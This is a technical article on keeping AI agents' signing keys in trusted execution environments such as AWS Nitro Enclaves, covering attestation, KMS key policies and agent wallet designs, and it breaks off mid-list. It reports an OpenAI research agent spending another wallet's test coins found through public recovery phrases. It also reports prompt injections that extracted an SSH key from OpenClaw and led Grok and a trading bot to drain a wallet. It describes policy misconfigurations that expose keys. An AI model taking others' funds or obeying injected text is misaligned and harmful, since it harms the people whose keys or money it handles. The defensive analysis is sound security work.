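# Trusted execution environments for AI agents' signing keys: what they protect and what they leave exposed

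## What is at risk when an AI agent can sign?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out. Some agents now make payments, trade cryptocurrency, change software or certify documents. For many of these acts, the agent needs a signing key, a secret number whose holder can produce signatures that others accept as the agent's. The key can be kept in a trusted execution environment (TEE), an isolated environment inside a computer, with memory that the surrounding operating system should be unable to read or alter. This should keep the key away from the machine's owner, intruders and the agent itself. The use of TEEs for AI agents is recent. One product that provides a TEE is the AWS Nitro Enclave, an isolated virtual machine on servers rented from Amazon Web Services (AWS).

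### Signatures and signing keys

A signing key is the private half of a key pair. The owner generates both keys together, keeps the signing key secret and shares the public key freely. To sign a message, a program uses the signing key and the message to compute a short string called the signature. Anyone with the public key can check whether the signature matches the message, and the check fails if even one character of the message has changed.

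The Schnorr scheme, a version of which Bitcoin uses, shows how a signer can prove knowledge of a secret key without revealing it. In its simplest form, the signing key is a random number x, and the public key is X = g^x, where g is a fixed element of a mathematical group in which nobody knows a practical way to compute x from X. To sign a message m, the signer picks a fresh random number r and computes R = g^r. The signer then uses a hash function H to turn R and m into a fixed-length fingerprint, e = H(R, m), and computes s = r + e·x. The signature is the pair (R, s). The verifier computes e the same way and checks that g^s = R·X^e, which holds because g^(r + e·x) = g^r·(g^x)^e. Because r masks x in the sum, the verifier learns that the signer knew x without learning x.

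Cryptographers call a signature scheme secure if an attacker who can request signatures on any messages he likes still cannot produce a valid signature on any other message. Under this definition, a message that an AI agent did sign, for whatever reason, is not a forgery, and the mathematics offers no protection against it.

A valid signature shows that someone with use of the key signed exactly these data, but not who signed or whether they had permission. According to Protos' *OpenAI agent questions its own ethics after going rogue to steal crypto*, an internal research model at OpenAI was assigned to deploy contracts on Sepolia, a test version of the Ethereum blockchain whose coins have no value, but it had no funded wallet. It searched publicly known recovery phrases (lists of words from which wallet software regenerates a signing key), checked 362 addresses, found one with just enough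 test coins and spent them, and the network could not distinguish the agent from the wallet's owner.

On a blockchain, a signature is usually the only authorisation required. A basic wallet is a key pair with a balance. The network carries out any correctly signed transfer that the balance covers, and no bank can reverse it. *Key Management for Autonomous AI Agents with Crypto Wallets*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, explains that an agent needs a private key to send tokens or call smart contracts (programs that run on the blockchain), and that it often has to run on a remote server because language models need so much computing power. One key can come to control a large sum without anyone having planned it. In *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*, pashpashpash describes giving an agent named Lobstar Wilde access to trading protocols. Strangers then created a cryptocurrency in the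 agent's name and made its wallet the recipient of the trading fees.

Outside finance, agents sign Git commits (recorded changes to a program's source code), documents, and release artifacts, the finished files that users download and install. *Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing Workflows* (Sambrook and Sovio, 2026) covers such signatures. An attacker with a developer's commit key can pass off a change as that developer's work, and an attacker with a release key can offer every user a program that their update software accepts as genuine. Programs also use similar keys to log in to remote servers over SSH, the standard protocol for remote login. The client signs data from the session, and the server lets it in.

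### Where the key usually sits

Agents' keys are mostly kept in a file, in an environment variable (a named value that the operating system passes to a program when it starts) or in the memory of a running process. The agent can access all three. Operating systems typically grant access by user account, and the tools an agent calls run with the agent's own rights, so even when everything works as designed, a command that prints a configuration file can also print a key.

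The usual improvements still leave the key exposed in memory. Sambrook and Sovio point out that a software vault keeps the key behind an interface but places it in raw form in the server's memory at the moment of use, where a memory dump recovers it. Handing the key to an isolated container only at runtime keeps it off the disk, but a process with enough privileges can still read it. This exposure is hard to avoid because the machine cannot compute the Schnorr signature value s without the private key x, and on an ordinary computer x then sits in memory that the administrator can inspect.

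Attackers look for keys in the places where developers usually store them. In August 2025, attackers added malware to Nx, a package of tools for software developers. According to Docker, the malicious script searched for .env files (text files that store environment variables), SSH keys and wallet keystores, and if it found an AI coding agent installed on the machine, it had the agent do the search. After a breach in April 2026, the hosting company Vercel (2026) told customers to treat signing keys in ordinary environment variables as potentially exposed and to replace them.

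An agent that can read a key can also reveal it, and sometimes does. OpenClaw, an open-source agent originally called Clawdbot (Kaspersky, *Don't get pinched*, 2026), did so in a test in January 2026. It runs on the user's own computer, where it can read and write files and execute commands. Matvey Kukuy, chief executive of the security firm Archestra AI, sent it an email containing a prompt injection, which is text in the material an agent reads that the agent treats as an instruction. He then asked it to check the mail and received a private key from the machine. Kukuy posted the result on 27 January and said the whole exercise took five minutes.

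ForkLog's *Critical Vulnerabilities Found in Clawdbot AI Agent for Cryptocurrency Theft* (2026), which reproduces the post, identifies the key as an OpenSSH key, which could be used to log in to servers but not to move money. Kukuy also used the post to advertise his company's protection against such attacks. His single demonstration shows that the leak was possible, but not how often the trick would have worked.

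Sambrook and Sovio give a stronger version of this, in which an email got private keys out of a production framework in under five minutes. The news report they cite, by The Hacker News (2026), is about a different incident. In February 2026 the security firm Hudson Rock reported that ordinary malware had copied a user's OpenClaw files, including device.json, which holds the private key that the agent uses for pairing and signing. The firm's chief technology officer, Alon Gal, thought the malware was probably a variant of Vidar, an off-the-shelf data stealer known since 2018. It had no special component for OpenClaw and copied files whose extensions or folder names suggested secrets. The thief got the signing key without having to deceive a language model. Hudson Rock lists what a thief could do with the key, such as signing messages as the victim's device, but reports no case of anyone doing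 so.

Newer models are harder to fool by email. Willison (2026) reports on a public challenge in which Fernando Irarrázaval invited people to extract a secret from his OpenClaw test instance, which ran on Anthropic's Opus 4.6 with written rules against revealing credentials. About 2,000 people made 6,000 attempts, and all failed. Willison still advises against any production system in which an injection could do irreversible damage, because a better method may still succeed. The challenge also tested only the model's resistance to deception, which does not stop malware from reading the file directly.

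### Keeping the key out of reach

A TEE keeps the key out of places that the agent and the malware can read. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* describes hardware that encrypts data before it enters memory and decrypts it only for the calculation, so the data stays confidential even if an intruder has taken over the operating system. Intel's SGX and AMD's SEV work roughly like this. A Nitro Enclave relies chiefly on the hypervisor, the software that divides one physical machine into several virtual ones. The hypervisor reserves memory and processor cores for the enclave and blocks the rest of the machine from accessing them.

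An enclave is one running instance of a TEE. The host is the machine and operating system around it. For a Nitro Enclave, the host is the customer's own rented server, which AWS calls the parent instance. A program on the host passes a request into the enclave and gets a signature back, while the key stays inside. Outsiders can use remote attestation, a signed statement from the platform, to check which code the enclave is running.

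The customer still has to trust everything that must work correctly for the key to stay safe, which is called the trusted computing base. In its guidance on TEE key managers for institutions, the Ethereum Foundation lists the chip vendor, the operator who has physical control of the machine, the code inside the enclave and the service that verifies attestations. It adds that if the enclave lacks a good source of randomness when it generates the key x, an attacker may be able to guess the key even though he cannot read it.

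Other ways of protecting keys differ from a TEE in what they can run and where the key lives:

- A hardware security module (HSM) is a dedicated tamper-resistant device that stores keys and usually performs only a fixed set of cryptographic operations, whereas a TEE runs a program of the customer's choosing, which can examine each request before signing.
- A Trusted Platform Module (TPM) is a small security chip that holds keys for one computer and, unlike a TEE, does not run the customer's programs.
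- Multi-party computation (MPC) splits the key into shares on several machines, which compute a signature together without ever assembling the key, so that no single machine has to be trustworthy.

The Ethereum Foundation regards HSMs as the baseline for physical tamper resistance and TEEs as a complement. TPMs are slow. Sambrook and Sovio measured about 341 milliseconds per signature on a TPM, against about one millisecond in a software emulator. With twenty agents signing at once, 67 of 100 calls failed because the agents' session tokens expired while their requests were queued.

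Cloud providers also offer key management services (KMS), which use or release keys under an access policy. One respondent on the Ethereum forum thought a KMS was the simpler option for an agent that already runs on AWS, because the agent could request signatures without ever holding the key.

### Key theft and key misuse

Key theft is when an attacker obtains a copy of the signing key. Key misuse is when an attacker gets the legitimate signer to sign something harmful without seeing the key. The forum post defines its problem as keeping the assets safe after someone has compromised the server. This leaves out the case where an uncompromised server signs a transfer its owner never wanted.

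That happened in May 2026 to a wallet linked to Grok, the chatbot on the social network X. The OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026), an AI-generated entry in the organisation's incident monitor, puts the transfer at 3 billion DRB tokens, worth $150,000 to $200,000. According to CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet*, someone posted a message in Morse code, and Grok reportedly translated it into plain English in a public reply that tagged Bankrbot, a trading bot. Bankrbot treated the reply as a command and broadcast the transfer. The original message has since disappeared, so its exact wording is uncertain. On this account, nobody had to copy a key, so better key storage would not have prevented the transfer.

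Misuse does not always involve deception. The malware in the Hudson Rock case also took a gateway token, which lets an attacker impersonate the user's client in requests to the agent's gateway. If a signing service accepts requests based on such a token alone, anyone who holds the token can obtain signatures, no matter how well the hardware protects the key.

Someone who steals the key can sign whatever he likes on his own computer, even after the owner has shut the agent down. Spending limits inside the enclave don't stop him, because he no longer needs the enclave, so the owner has to revoke the key or move the funds before the thief takes them. Someone who misuses the key without stealing it needs the legitimate signer for every signature. The owner can cut him off by stopping the signer, and rules inside the signer can block his requests, but a single signature may still empty a wallet.

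Sambrook and Sovio observe that when hardware stores the key, attackers shift from trying to read it to trying to "convince the agent to invoke the key." Splitting the key among several machines has the same weakness. If each machine runs a copy of the agent and every copy reads the same deceptive message, the copies may well agree on the same harmful transaction.

How much a TEE helps therefore depends on what the attacker controls. One person may hold several of the positions below. For example, an employee might administer the host and also maintain the enclave's code.

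| What the attacker controls | What that includes | Who it might be |
|---|---|---|
| The host | The operating system, storage and network traffic around the enclave, and the power to start or stop it | An intruder with administrator rights, or the company that runs the agent |
| The build and access policy | The source code and tools that produce the enclave's program, or the rules on which program may use the key | A dishonest developer, a cloud administrator, or the supplier of a tampered software package |
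| The physical hardware | The processor, the memory modules and the connections between them | Data-centre staff, or someone with the machine in a laboratory |
| The agent's inputs | Emails, web pages, documents and tool descriptions that the agent reads | Anyone who can put text in front of the agent |
| The caller's credentials | The token, password or cloud role with which a program requests a signature | Someone whose malware has copied a configuration file |

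## How does an enclave tie a signing key to one program?

A Nitro Enclave starts with no signing key in memory, so its program has to create one or fetch one from outside. A stored key is safe only if no other program can fetch it the same way. To ensure this, the AWS hypervisor computes a hash of the code it loads into the enclave, called the measurement, and signs a document that contains it. AWS Key Management Service (KMS) checks the document and releases the signing key only if the measurement matches the access policy.

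### Inside a Nitro Enclave

The hypervisor reserves memory and processor cores for an enclave from the parent instance's share. The parent copies the program into that memory and asks the hypervisor to start it. According to AWS's *What is Nitro Enclaves?*, no user of the parent can then reach the enclave's data, not even root, which has full administrator rights. Because the isolation does not depend on one manufacturer's chips, enclaves run on most Intel and AMD servers at AWS and on those with Amazon's Graviton processor.

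The enclave is a virtual machine with its own Linux kernel, but it has no disk, no network card and no way to log in. Its only connection to the outside is a vsock, a local socket that ends on the parent instance. A proxy program on the parent forwards traffic between the enclave and KMS. AWS's *Nitro Enclaves concepts* explains that the encrypted session runs between KMS and the enclave. The parent therefore cannot read the traffic, although it can delay or drop it.

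Secrets can also leak through the socket, because the hypervisor does not check what the program sends. In a walkthrough of an Ethereum signer, AWS warns developers that a stack trace, the printout a program produces when it fails, could expose the key to the host.

When the parent instance stops, its enclaves stop too and lose everything in memory. A signing key that existed only there would disappear at the first restart, and if it controlled a blockchain wallet, the owner would lose the money too. So the program has to store a copy outside the enclave, encrypted so that only an enclave with approved measurements can recover it. Engineers call this sealing, and on Nitro, KMS handles part of it.

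### How the hypervisor measures a program

Developers package an enclave's program as an enclave image file. It contains a Linux kernel, the command line with which the kernel boots, and at least two archives of files, or ramdisks, which the kernel unpacks into memory. The first ramdisk holds the start-up program and the driver for talking to the hypervisor, and the next holds the application. The hypervisor hashes these parts with SHA-384, a function that turns data of any length into 48 bytes, and keeps the results in platform configuration registers (PCRs). AWS's *Cryptographic attestation* defines six of them:

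| Register | What the hash covers | What a match tells the verifier |
|---|---|---|
| PCR0 | Kernel, boot command line and all ramdisks | The enclave runs exactly this image |
| PCR1 | Kernel, boot command line and first ramdisk | The operating system and start-up files are the expected ones |
| PCR2 | The application's files | The application is the expected one |
| PCR3 | The full name of the parent instance's IAM role | The parent has this role, an identity to which AWS attaches permissions |
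| PCR4 | The parent's instance ID | The enclave runs on this particular virtual server |
| PCR8 | The certificate with which the developer signed the image | Someone with the matching private key approved the image |

The security firm Trail of Bits worked out the formulas from AWS's published code and its own experiments. In Trail of Bits' *A few notes on AWS Nitro Enclaves*, the first register comes out as

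PCR0 = SHA-384(48 zero bytes | SHA-384(kernel | command line | all ramdisks)),

where the bar means that one string of bytes follows directly after the other. PCR1 and PCR2 use the same formula on their own parts of the image, and PCR8 uses it on the certificate. The 48 zero bytes are the register's starting value. Trusted Platform Modules fill their registers in a similar way, by hashing the old value together with the new data.

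A developer can compute PCR3 from the role's full identifier, its Amazon Resource Name (ARN). In AWS's example, a role named Webserver in account 123456789012 has the ARN `arn:aws:iam::123456789012:role/Webserver`. The developer appends this text to 48 zero bytes and hashes the whole with SHA-384, which gives a value beginning with 78fce75d. The hash has to cover the full ARN because anyone can create a role called Webserver in their own account, and the different account number changes the hash. PCR3 stays the same if an administrator gives the role new permissions, because it covers only the ARN.

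PCR4 works the same way with the instance ID. A developer can calculate PCR3 before any server exists, but can't calculate PCR4 until AWS assigns the instance ID at launch.

Trail of Bits found that the hypervisor computes PCR0 by joining the parts of an image without marking where one ends and the next begins. Moving bytes from the start of the application's ramdisk to the end of the start-up ramdisk would therefore leave PCR0 unchanged. Trail of Bits knew of no way to exploit this, but it recommends checking PCR1 and PCR2 as well, since both would change. It also found that `nitro-cli describe-eif`, the command for inspecting an image file, reads the file differently from the hypervisor and can report different measurements. It is safer to rebuild a stranger's image from source, or to start it and get the measurements from the hypervisor.

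These measurements cover the code at the moment of loading, so they don't include settings or anything else that enters later through the socket. Suppose a signing program has a daily spending limit. Nobody can raise a limit stored in the image without changing PCR0, but if the host sends the limit through the socket at start-up, it can send a higher one and every register will still match.

### The attestation document

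An enclave that wants to show its measurements to an outside service asks the hypervisor for an attestation document. Only a program inside the enclave can make this request. AWS's *Verifying the root of trust* lists the contents:

- The PCR values, the time of issue and the identity of the hypervisor module that issued the document
- A certificate for the key that signed the document, and the chain of certificates that connects it to AWS's root certificate
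- A public key of the enclave's choosing, with which others can encrypt data to the enclave (optional)
- A nonce, a fresh value that the verifier chose for this request (optional)
- User data, up to 1,024 bytes of whatever the program wants to add (optional)

The hypervisor computes the PCR values itself, but it copies the public key, the nonce and the user data from the program without checking them. The signature therefore proves that a program with those PCR values supplied the user data, but not that the data are true.

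KMS verifies these documents itself. A company that uses some other key service has to write its own verifier, which needs to go through these checks:

1. Decode the document. It is in CBOR, a compact binary format, inside a standard signature wrapper called COSE.
2. Follow the certificates from the document's own certificate up to AWS's root certificate. The verifier must already have the root from a source it trusts and must have compared it with the fingerprint that AWS publishes. A forger can put any root he likes into his own document.
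3. Confirm that today's date falls within the validity period of every certificate. AWS tells verifiers to switch off the lookup of revocation lists, which name certificates withdrawn early.
4. Check the signature on the document with the public key in the document's certificate.
5. Compare the PCR values with the expected ones.
6. If the verifier sent a nonce, check that the same value came back, so that nobody can pass off an old document as a new one.

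The last two checks depend on what the service needs to verify, and AWS leaves the service's operator and the enclave's developer to agree on them. Skipping the comparison of PCR values would be a serious mistake, because a valid signature and certificate chain show only that some Nitro Enclave produced the document, and anyone with an AWS account can start one.

The document travels to KMS inside the encrypted session, so the host does not see it in transit. If the program leaked a copy, the host could send it to KMS with its own request but could not decrypt the answer, because KMS encrypts the answer with the public key in the document, and the matching private key exists only in the enclave's memory. The host cannot substitute its own public key without invalidating the document's signature. It could start a second enclave whose program requests a document containing the host's public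 key, but that program would have a different PCR0.

### From key creation to a signed transaction

The following example traces a wallet key from its creation to an Ethereum payment and involves three keys. K stays inside KMS. D is a data key, which KMS makes on request for encrypting other data. The wallet's signing key is x.

1. The enclave starts for the first time and generates a temporary RSA key pair. RSA is a widely used encryption method, and AWS's *RecipientInfo* allows only one variant of it for this purpose. The enclave asks the hypervisor for an attestation document that contains the public half.
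2. The enclave sends KMS the document with a GenerateDataKey request. KMS verifies the document and compares its PCR values with the key policy of K. It then creates D and returns two encrypted copies of it, one under K and one under the enclave's public key.
3. The enclave decrypts its copy of D. It picks the signing key x at random, derives the wallet's address from it, encrypts x with D and erases D from memory.
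4. The enclave hands the encrypted x and the copy of D under K to the host, which can keep both in ordinary storage. To read x, the host would need D, and to read D it would need KMS to decrypt it.
5. The server restarts. The new enclave runs the same program but has no x, and it generates a new temporary RSA key pair. The host sends it the two stored items, the transaction to sign, and temporary AWS credentials for calling KMS.
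6. The enclave sends KMS a Decrypt request with the encrypted D and a new attestation document. KMS verifies the document, compares the measurements, decrypts D with K and returns D encrypted to the enclave's new public key.
7. The enclave recovers D, uses it to decrypt x, signs the transaction and returns it through the socket. The host broadcasts it to the network.

The signature in the last step uses ECDSA. The program hashes the transaction to a number z, chooses a secret number k for this one signature, derives a number r from k, and computes s = (z + r·x)/k, where x is the signing key and all arithmetic is modulo a fixed large prime. The network receives r and s. Anyone who learns k can solve the equation for x, so k and x both have to stay inside the enclave. Both also depend on the enclave's source of randomness. An enclave can also get random bytes from KMS with the GenerateRandom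 operation, which returns them encrypted so that only the enclave can read them.

AWS's sample application for Ethereum follows the same path from the restart onwards, but its key is created outside the enclave. The user generates the wallet key with OpenSSL on an ordinary computer, or exports it from an existing wallet such as MetaMask, then pastes it into a small cloud function, which encrypts it with a KMS key and stores the result. From then on, only the enclave can decrypt the stored copy. But the original has already been on the user's computer and in the cloud function's input, and no later attestation can show that nobody kept it. This hardly matters for a test wallet, but if an agent handles other people's money, its key should be generated in the enclave.

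KMS can also generate the wallet key itself. AWS's *generate_data_key_pair* describes an operation that creates a key pair on secp256k1, the elliptic curve that Ethereum uses. If the request includes an attestation document, KMS returns the private key in two forms, one encrypted to the enclave and one encrypted under a KMS key for storage, so the private key is never in plaintext on the customer's machines outside the enclave. If the request has no attestation document, the same operation returns the private key in plaintext to the caller, so the policy must apply the same conditions to this operation as to Decrypt.

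### The key policy

The key policy is the text in which the owner of a KMS key states who may do what with it. A statement for the example could look like this, with the hashes shortened:

```json
{
  "Sid": "ReleaseToSigner",
  "Effect": "Allow",
  "Action": ["kms:GenerateDataKey", "kms:Decrypt"],
  "Principal": {"AWS": "arn:aws:iam::123456789012:role/Webserver"},
  "Resource": "*",
  "Condition": {"StringEqualsIgnoreCase": {
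    "kms:RecipientAttestation:PCR0": "7fb5c5...fe23e4",
    "kms:RecipientAttestation:PCR1": "235c9e...ca5286",
    "kms:RecipientAttestation:PCR2": "0f0ac3...9ea79d",
    "kms:RecipientAttestation:PCR3": "78fce7...6921e6"
  }}
}
```

The principal is the role whose credentials must accompany the request, and all four measurements must match. PCR3 is needed because the principal line checks only the credentials, which a thief can use from anywhere. Without PCR3, a thief with stolen credentials and a copy of the image could start the identical program on a server in his own account, where he controls the host. He still could not read the key, but he could ask the program for signatures. PCR3 prevents this because his server's role has a different ARN.

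If someone changes one byte of the application, PCR0 and PCR2 take entirely new values, while PCR1 stays the same because the kernel and start-up files have not changed. The changed program starts normally and receives a validly signed attestation document. When it requests D from KMS, the values in the document do not match the policy, so KMS rejects the request. The encrypted signing key is still on the disk, but the changed program cannot use it.

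KMS withholds the key from a changed program whether the change is a security fix or a back door, so after every update an administrator must put the new values into the policy before the new version can sign. A policy can instead rely on PCR8, which stays the same for every image signed under the same certificate. Whoever holds that certificate's private key then decides which programs get the wallet key. Adding PCR4 makes a policy stricter by tying it to the server's instance ID. If AWS replaces the server after a fault, the new one has a different ID, and the enclave cannot recover its key until someone edits the policy.

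The conditions restrict only the statement that contains them. KMS permits a request if any statement allows it and none forbids it, so one permission without an attestation condition undoes the protection. AWS notes on its page about attested platforms that a KMS key created without a policy gets a default one. That policy gives the owner's account full access and lets the account's administrators grant Decrypt to any role. If a developer adds the enclave's statement but leaves the default one in place, a role with such a grant can decrypt D without an enclave.

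Prowler, a program that scans cloud accounts for insecure settings, rates a missing attestation condition as a high-severity fault. Prowler's *kms_key_enclave_attestation_not_enforced* gives the example of a compromised parent instance that has permission to decrypt. An AWS policy can also explicitly deny Decrypt and the key-generation operations to every request without attestation, and this denial overrides any permission. *AWS KMS Policy for TEE Auto-Unseal*, from the documentation of Containment Chamber, a project that keeps secrets in enclaves, includes such a denial.

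AWS also records the measurements in CloudTrail, its log of requests. An owner can look up which program obtained the secret and when.

### Why the signing has to happen inside the enclave

KMS can keep the wallet key and sign Ethereum transactions for the enclave, so that the key never enters it, but KMS cannot restrict signing to an enclave. AWS's *Condition keys for Nitro Enclaves* and its page on attested platforms list the same five operations to which attestation conditions apply (Decrypt, DeriveSharedSecret, GenerateDataKey, GenerateDataKeyPair and GenerateRandom), and Sign is not one of them. According to AWS's *API Sign*, a signing request contains the message, the type of message, the key's name, the signing algorithm and two administrative fields, none of which can hold an attestation document.

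All five operations return something secret. According to AWS's comparison of the two request types, an ordinary request returns the secret in plaintext, while an attested request returns it encrypted to the public key in the attestation document. AWS gives no reason for excluding Sign, but it is probably because signatures are meant to be published, so encrypting them to the enclave would be pointless. Checking the enclave's measurements before signing would still be useful for an agent's wallet, but KMS does not offer this.

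If KMS held the wallet key, the policy could only specify which role may call Sign. In AWS's sample application, the enclave has no AWS identity, so a server program on the parent instance fetches the credentials of the parent's role and passes them into the enclave. KMS could not distinguish the enclave's Sign requests from those of an intruder on the parent, so the intruder could have any transaction signed without using the enclave or obtaining the key.

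To distinguish the enclave from its host, a developer could seal a separate AWS credential for the enclave and give only that credential permission to call Sign. But anyone who obtained the credential could get signatures from anywhere, so the enclave would have to guard it as carefully as a signing key. If the credential were stolen, an administrator could cancel it at once, whereas the owner of a stolen wallet key has to move the money.

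The usual arrangement is therefore the one in the worked example, where KMS controls the release of the key and the enclave does the signing. AWS gave further reasons for this when it introduced its sample application. KMS did not support BLS12-381, the curve Ethereum's validators use to sign, and it charged a dollar a month for each key it held, which is expensive for a service with many wallets. With sealing, one KMS key can protect any number of wallet keys. However, x is in the enclave's memory in plaintext while the program signs, so a fault in the program can expose it, unlike a key that never leaves KMS.

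The same five operations accept attestation from NitroTPM, a newer AWS feature that measures a whole rented server instead of an enclave. The register numbers mean different things in NitroTPM. According to AWS's *NitroTPM Attestation Document contents*, PCR4 covers the boot manager's code, and PCR0 and PCR1 are constants. AWS's *Condition keys for NitroTPM* therefore lists separate condition names, and a policy written for one system does not match documents from the other.

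### Why a verifier must refuse debug mode

Developers can start an enclave in debug mode, which lets the parent instance read the enclave's console output. This helps them find errors, but it also lets the host see into a program that should be closed to it. To distinguish a debug enclave from a normal one, the hypervisor fills every PCR in its attestation document with zeros.

A policy that lists the real measurements rejects these documents, because no real hash is all zeros. The danger comes from policies written for testing. AWS's reference page says that debug documents cannot be used for cryptographic attestation, but the Ethereum walkthrough tells developers testing in debug mode to enter zeros as the expected PCR0, because KMS would otherwise reject their requests. KMS evidently accepts debug documents if the policy lists zeros.

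Such a policy no longer identifies any program. All debug enclaves have the same zeros, whether they run the wallet's signer or ten lines of code that print the decrypted key to the console. Anyone who controls the parent instance and has its role's credentials can start the ten-line version and read the key. Anjuna's *Updating the KMS policy to authorize AWS Nitro Enclaves*, a manual from a company that sells enclave software, starts users with an all-zero policy and tells them never to let debug enclaves reach production secrets. The easiest way to follow this advice is to test with a separate KMS key and a worthless wallet, so that a leftover test policy can't release anything valuable.

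A company that runs its own verifier should have it reject PCRs that are all zeros, which indicate a debug enclave. A verifier that checks the signature and certificates but does not compare the PCRs with expected values will accept a debug enclave like any other.

### Sealing on Intel SGX, and confidential virtual machines

On Intel SGX, a program can seal a secret without an outside service. An SGX enclave is a protected region of memory inside an ordinary process. As the enclave loads, the processor hashes its contents into a measurement called MRENCLAVE, which serves roughly the same purpose as PCR0. The manufacturer also fuses a secret into each processor. When the enclave requests a sealing key, the processor derives one from this secret and the enclave's measurement. The program encrypts the signing key with the sealing key and gives the encrypted key to the host to store.

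After a restart, the same program on the same processor gets the same sealing key. If one byte of the program has changed, the measurement is different, and the processor derives a different key that cannot decrypt the stored data. The enclave can instead request a key derived from MRSIGNER, a hash of the developer's public key. Much like PCR8, MRSIGNER stays the same across updates.

So SGX can recover a key without KMS, a key policy or a network connection. But the sealed data are tied to one physical chip. If that chip fails or the cloud provider moves the program to another machine, nobody can decrypt the data, and a wallet is lost if its only key was stored there. Operators who want a backup have to send the key to a second enclave or an outside service, which requires remote attestation. With KMS, the same Nitro image can recover its key on any suitable server, provided the policy does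 not include PCR4.

Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine, known as a confidential virtual machine. A developer can run ordinary software in it without rewriting the software as an enclave. The measurement at launch often covers only the firmware and other initial contents of memory, so the developer must also have the kernel and application measured. Otherwise, a machine with an approved measurement can load an unapproved program.

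| System | What it isolates | Who vouches for the measurement | How a signing key usually survives a restart |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS Nitro Enclaves | A small virtual machine without disk or network | AWS, through its hypervisor | KMS releases it after attestation |
| Intel SGX | Part of one process | Intel, through keys in the processor | The processor derives a sealing key, or an outside service releases the signing key |
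| Intel TDX | A whole virtual machine | Intel, through keys in the processor | An outside service releases it after attestation |
| AMD SEV-SNP | A whole virtual machine | AMD, through a security processor on the chip | An outside service releases it, or the security processor derives a sealing key |

The three processor-based systems also handle debug mode differently from Nitro. The measurement of a debug machine looks normal, and a separate flag in the attestation shows that debugging is on. A verifier that compares only measurements will accept the machine, whereas on Nitro it would reject a debug enclave because the measurements are zeros.

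The most important difference is whom the customer must trust. SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP are designed to protect against a potentially malicious cloud provider's hypervisor. The processor isolates the memory, and the chip maker certifies the attestation key. On Nitro, the hypervisor isolates and measures the enclave, and the result is authenticated with AWS's own certificates. According to Trail of Bits, Nitro customers must trust AWS completely, while SGX divides the trust between Intel and the cloud provider.

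When an agent's wallet runs at AWS, AWS also runs KMS and usually stores the encrypted key. Moving K to an outside key service would take the release decision away from AWS, but that service would still rely on documents that AWS signs. With a confidential virtual machine, the owner still has to trust the cloud provider if the machine gets its signing key from the provider's own key management service, whatever the processor guarantees. Customers who already trust AWS with their business may not mind, since their main worry is an intruder on their own server or a dishonest employee. This reliance on the provider matters more to outsiders who are asked to trust an agent, and to anyone whose wallet is valuable enough to tempt someone at the cloud provider.

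## Should the agent run inside the enclave or outside it?

An enclave can contain only the program that signs, the signer and the rules on what it may sign, or the entire agent. Each addition lets the measurement cover more of what happens before a signature, but also adds code that could expose the key. To compare these options, suppose an agent receives a supplier's $40 invoice by email, decides to pay it, and needs a signature to transfer that amount in stablecoins, crypto tokens meant to stay worth a dollar each.

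### Only the signer in the enclave

In the smallest design, the agent runs on an ordinary server. It reads the invoice and builds an unsigned transaction with the supplier's address and the amount. A server program on the parent instance passes the transaction into the enclave and gets a signature back, as in AWS's sample application for Ethereum.

The measurement covers the signer and the small operating system beneath it. The agent sees the transaction and the signature but never the key. Apart from AWS's hypervisor and KMS, the owner has to trust only a program short enough for one person to review. The owner also keeps control of the key, because an administrator can stop the enclave, withdraw the permission to decrypt, or change the key policy so that a recovery program can read the key.

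However, the signer signs whatever it receives. If a prompt injection in the invoice replaces the supplier's address, the signer signs the altered payment. An intruder on the host can also bypass the agent and submit their own transaction.

### A separate credential for the agent

An enclave can check who is asking before it signs. MetaMask's *Design server wallets for AI agents with ERC-8004* (2025), a reference design from a crypto wallet maker, does this with two keys. The account key controls the money, and only the enclave may sign with it. The agent holds the agent key and uses it to sign each request to the enclave. The blockchain does not accept the agent key's signatures, so it cannot move money by itself.

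Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange that also sells wallet services, calls its version of the agent key a Wallet Secret. AWS says it is separate from the key a developer uses to log in to Coinbase's interface, so a thief who steals only the login key can't get signatures. In an early version of the service, according to Coinbase's *Welcome to Wallet API v2*, one Wallet Secret gave access to all of a developer's accounts. If ten agents each held that secret, a thief could have gained access to every wallet by stealing it from any one of them.

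If the agent authenticates its requests to the enclave with a credential, an intruder on the enclave's host cannot forge or alter them unless the agent runs on the same host. In that case, the intruder can copy the credential from the agent's memory. Running the agent and the enclave on separate machines is therefore safer, and customers of wallet services usually do this.

The owner can also cancel a stolen credential without moving the money, but MetaMask's reference design partly loses this advantage. Its database, which is outside the enclave, stores the account's signing key encrypted with the agent key, and an export request returns this encrypted copy. Someone who steals the agent key and obtains the copy can therefore decrypt the signing key. A policy in the enclave can refuse the export, but it can't stop a thief from copying the database. Replacing the agent key afterwards doesn't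 help, because the signing key stays the same and the old agent key still decrypts the thief's copy.

Coinbase avoids this weakness by encrypting each wallet key with a data key that KMS protects, as in the worked example above. But it lets developers export keys over an encrypted channel to their own software, so developers should check whether their agent's credential is enough to request an export.

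The companies also replace credentials differently. In MetaMask's design, the old agent key authenticates the new one, so a thief with the old key could replace it before the owner does and lock the owner out, unless a policy requires further proof. According to Coinbase's *Security*, a customer who loses a Wallet Secret deletes it and creates another in the company's web portal. This helps an owner who has lost everything else, but it makes the portal login as valuable as the secret. Coinbase recommends protecting the login with a physical security key or a passkey.

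Some agent wallets use an email login instead. Coinbase's *Agentic Wallet CLI* describes a wallet that an agent opens with a one-time code sent by email. Circle, which issues the stablecoin USDC, sends such codes for its agent wallets and warns customers never to give an agent unrestricted access to the inbox. Anyone who can read the code can log in and change the spending rules. The agent in the example reads invoices from an inbox, and if the codes arrive there too, a prompt injection could give an attacker the owner's control of the wallet.

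### Signer and signing policy in the enclave

MetaMask acknowledges that hiding the key achieves little by itself, because it considers an agent that holds a secret for calling the TEE no more secure than one with direct access to the signer. This overstates the problem when the owner can cancel the secret. Still, that concern, along with MetaMask's expectation that agents will hallucinate and behave unpredictably, explains why it wants a TEE mainly for the policy engine, a program that checks each request against the signing policy. MetaMask rejected multi-party computation for this purpose because a signature took four to five seconds with five machines. Coinbase's enclave typically signs in under 200 milliseconds, according to AWS.

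Turnkey (2025), a company that runs wallets for other companies' applications, divides the work among specialised Nitro Enclaves. The owner's account, which Turnkey calls an organisation, lists its users, their public keys, the policies and the encrypted wallet secrets. The $40 payment would go through these steps:

1. The agent builds the unsigned transaction, adds the time, and signs the whole request with its own credential.
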